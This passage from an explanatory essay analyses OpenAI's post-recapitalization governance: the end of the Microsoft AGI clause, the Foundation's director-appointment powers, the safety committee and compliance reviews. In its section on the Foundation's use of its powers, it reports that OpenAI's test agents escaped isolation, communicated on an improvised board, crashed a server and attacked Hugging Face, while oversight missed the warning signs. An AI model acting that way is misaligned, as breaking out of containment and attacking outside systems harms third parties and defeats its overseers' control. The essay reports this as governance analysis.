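Under the new agreement, Microsoft can use the AGI model for another four and a half years, which the old terms would not have allowed. It loses access to research methods two and a half years earlier than it would if nobody verified AGI before the end of 2030. It also loses its revenue share on everything, including OpenAI's older products. The page's wording excluded only the AGI system from the commercial terms, so the old terms may have protected Microsoft's income better, though not its access to technology.

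The reported profit test would change the old column completely. By 2028 the threshold might have risen above $156 billion, and OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Even if the board had decided that the model was AGI, Microsoft's license could still have covered it.

### How the clause ended

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that nothing announced that day changed the terms they had published in October. On AGI, in the lines Willison quotes, they wrote that the "definition and processes are unchanged". This confirmed that the contract still defined AGI, but the companies didn't publish the definition.

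Two months later the two companies replaced the terms. OpenAI announced on April 27, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), that Microsoft's license to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but subject to a total cap. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as what Microsoft got for giving up exclusivity.

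The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force, "as far as I can tell". The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* reported that the companies had officially dropped it. The published terms mostly support this. Exclusivity was supposed to last until AGI but ended immediately, and the revenue share now has a fixed end date instead of running until AGI was verified.

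The new end date favors either OpenAI or Microsoft, depending on when the panel would have verified AGI. In the 2028 example, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue on June 30 of that year under the October agreement. Under the amendment, it has to keep paying for another two and a half years unless it reaches the cap first. But the October statement gave no final date for the revenue share if the panel never verified AGI, so OpenAI is better off with the amendment if verification would have come after 2030 or not at all.

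The April announcement does not address one October term, Microsoft's right to research methods until the panel verifies AGI or until the end of 2030. If that term survived, the panel could still have a small role, but the right would expire by the end of 2030 whatever the panel decides. The Verge's report suggests that the term did not survive.

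## Did the nonprofit keep control?

With the AGI clause gone from the Microsoft agreement, the nonprofit can influence what happens to an AGI system only through its control of OpenAI itself. The OpenAI Foundation legally "continues to control" OpenAI Group, as the current page states, but it has less control than the nonprofit used to. Until October 2025, the nonprofit could in principle overrule any decision in the business. The Foundation now chooses the directors who manage the business and has a direct say only on safety and a few major corporate changes.

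The terms are in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and in two agreements OpenAI made so that state regulators would not oppose the recapitalization. The agreement with California is the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The agreement with Delaware is a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice lists its conditions in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two agreements largely overlap, and Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in them in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

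### Who can appoint and remove directors?

The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. This right is separate from its 26 percent stake and lasts for as long as it keeps the Class N stock. Under the California memorandum, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
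- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with an exception for some Class B stock, create shares that vote on directors
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock

OpenAI correctly writes on the page that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time", but doesn't mention that shareholders can remove them too. According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

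The PBC's board now appears to have nine voting members, so the other shareholders could remove at most three a year. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, they would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes. They would need Microsoft's support, because everyone else held only 47 percent of the company when the recapitalization closed. Shareholders can remove a director they consider too devoted to the mission, but the Foundation chooses the replacement.

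### The safety rule and the committee

A PBC's directors normally balance several interests, but the attorneys general required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If delaying a risky model would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales, the directors would have to ignore that loss when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. They could still consider revenue when setting its price.

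A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. As Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the certificate doesn't define the term. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the most direct power. OpenAI (2024) set it up in May of that year to make recommendations to the full board, with Altman as one of its members. The California memorandum gives it much more authority:

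- It must remain a committee of the Foundation.
- The PBC must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models.
- It can halt the release of a model even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend all of its board meetings.

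The memorandum defines the SSC's detailed powers by reference to a board resolution of September 15, 2024. OpenAI has not published that resolution, so outsiders know that the SSC can stop a release, but not which other decisions need its approval.

### How did critics and regulators judge the result?

OpenAI's page calls its structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". When Anthropic, a rival AI company, went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust could appoint a majority of its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it appoints all of the PBC's directors. But most of the Foundation's directors have appointed themselves to the PBC's board. OpenAI's claim is defensible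 if "strongest" refers to legal power, but much weaker if it refers to independence.

Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal but a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's old control. It also argued that the nonprofit had lost its governance of AGI. It said that when Microsoft's licenses excluded AGI, OpenAI could have decided not to commercialize AGI if that was best for humanity.

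The SSC can halt the release of a dangerous AGI system, and the Foundation can replace directors who misuse one. But if the system is safe, the board would still have to decide who should benefit from it and whether to sell it at all, and the Foundation could influence those decisions only by changing the board.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejected the restructuring outright. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit only formally in control. On this view, more legal powers would not help, because the directors would not use them.

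Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, defended the deal by citing its conditions, saying OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also gained new means of enforcement. OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with California's attorney general, and the Foundation must give that office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a reduction in its Class N rights. California can take disputes over the memorandum to court in San Francisco.

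Not For Private Gain said these terms might lead to more oversight in practice than before, even though the Foundation, which the attorneys general supervise as a charity, now controls less of the business. I think that is right, but it answers only part of Public Citizen's objection, because an attorney general who can enforce a duty after the directors neglect it still cannot make daily safety decisions for them.

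### The same people on both boards

By September 2026, the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom were apparently also directors of the PBC. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to replace a PBC director. The two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would therefore need four of the other nine to vote with them.

OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance". Before the recapitalization, a single board already governed both the charity and the business. Its directors had one overriding duty, to the mission, but directors now also have to consider shareholders when they act for the PBC.

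Not For Private Gain warned that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" as protection for the mission. That power would mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Transformer reported in October 2025 that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman, which would make the problem worse.

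The attorneys general anticipated that directors who sit on both boards could have conflicting loyalties. On safety, the mission-only rule gives these directors the same duty on both boards. They must also attend annual training on their duties. These measures do little for matters outside safety, where the directors would be reviewing their own decisions.

OpenAI had dropped the promise of an independent majority from its page, but California also restored it for the PBC's board. The new definition of independence is stricter than the 2023 one because it excludes employees, managers and anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the PBC's board decides who meets it. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs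 a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers.

### Has the Foundation used its powers?

The best evidence that the nonprofit has kept control is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the SSC's requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

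This sworn testimony makes it hard to argue that the committee exists only on paper. But Kolter's account, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, doesn't identify the models or give the dates or lengths of the delays, so the requests could have come before the recapitalization. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the delays did it little harm.

Taylor's testimony suggests otherwise. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that it was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research staff, and nobody expected the Foundation to run its own laboratory. But under the agreements the Foundation is supposed to oversee the PBC's safety work, and Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, didn't mention that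 role.

The Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025, although its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By then it had held the new stake for just two months. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

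The most serious test came in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed how OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack:

- **May 12:** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated began exchanging messages on an improvised board. This was the day Kolter testified.
- **June 27:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
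- **July 4–7:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- **July 16–21:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then revealed that its models were responsible.

The SSC's power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the agents attacked during testing. Its power to oversee model development might have, if the committee knew about the earlier warnings, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did. Kolter is entitled to the information that the PBC's directors receive, but this helps little if employees don't tell the directors about a problem. OpenAI later announced that the SSC would oversee the investigation.

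Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of the incident. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to prove. The rule governs what directors may consider, so a director who considered only the mission but badly misjudged the risk would not have broken it. Evidence of a breach would have to come from records of the directors' reasons, and OpenAI has not published any.

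The review's criticism of staffing is stronger. It found no public evidence that the SSC, whose members are part-time directors, had any dedicated staff. California's memorandum obliges the PBC to provide the Foundation with reasonable staff and resources for free, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation can fix that itself.

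Across all 20 commitments, the review found no definite breach:

| Rating in September 2026 | Commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The eight presumptions are mostly a result of secrecy. For instance, OpenAI has not revealed whether the contract giving the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right is in force.

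OpenAI released a major model, Astra, in early September, soon after warning that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. The SSC had the final say on such releases, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting. The committee presumably allowed the release, but OpenAI's public statements don't show what the committee asked for beforehand.

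### What did the courts decide?

The trial produced useful testimony but no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. On May 18, 2026, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired, according to INDmoney's *OpenAI Confidentially Files For IPO* (2026). The trial therefore neither approved OpenAI's structure nor proved wrongdoing.

The attorneys general can still act. Aguilar and Bracy, of the nonprofit coalition EyesOnOpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They didn't say what it covers. They also argued that a court could order OpenAI to give the Foundation more equity, because no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Delaware did hire an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to help analyze the transaction, but the state's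 announcement doesn't give the bank's conclusion, so the public still can't check whether the price was fair.

### Did OpenAI meet the October 2026 deadlines?

By October 28, 2026, OpenAI had to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the SSC and attend the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano published a statement about joining on September 9, 2026.

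This meets Delaware's condition, which requires two Foundation directors who are not on the PBC's board. California's condition requires one more "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify, and OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the PBC's board. If it means anyone on the Foundation's board at the deadline, he qualifies. The second reading seems more natural to me, since the condition is meant to give the Foundation another director without duties to shareholders. Confusingly, OpenAI's page lists Christiano but still says that a second director "will" move to serving only on the Foundation's board.

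Christiano is also a less deferential board member than critics might have expected. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

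OpenAI's first annual report on progress toward its mission should provide some of that evidence. California requires the PBC to publish such reports "at least annually", so the first is due around the same October anniversary. None had appeared by early September. The current page doesn't mention one, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since then.

### What would a stock listing change?

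In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing (Fortune, 2026). In August, its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

Selling ordinary shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right comes from the Class N stock. Aguilar and Bracy note that the Foundation could sell its entire ordinary stake and still control the board. This protects the charity's beneficiaries, but Aguilar and Bracy see it as a risk to investors that regulators should make OpenAI disclose, because the charity controlling the company must put its mission above the share price.

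The Foundation's defense against the removal of directors would become weaker, though, as its ordinary stake shrank. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may already have reduced that stake to 22.3 percent. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need the following majorities:

| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of the other votes needed to remove a director |
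| --- | --- |
| 26% | 90% |
| 22.3% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% |
| None | 67% |

Shareholders could still remove at most a third of the board in twelve months, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements. But a director who expected to lose a removal vote might pay more attention to shareholders.

The Foundation could also give up control voluntarily. California's memorandum leaves the decision to relinquish the Class N stock to the Foundation's board. A listing doesn't automatically require notice to the attorney general, but a change of control or a material cut to the Class N rights does. The state would then have at least 21 days to examine the plan and go to court if it believed the directors were breaching their duty to the charity.
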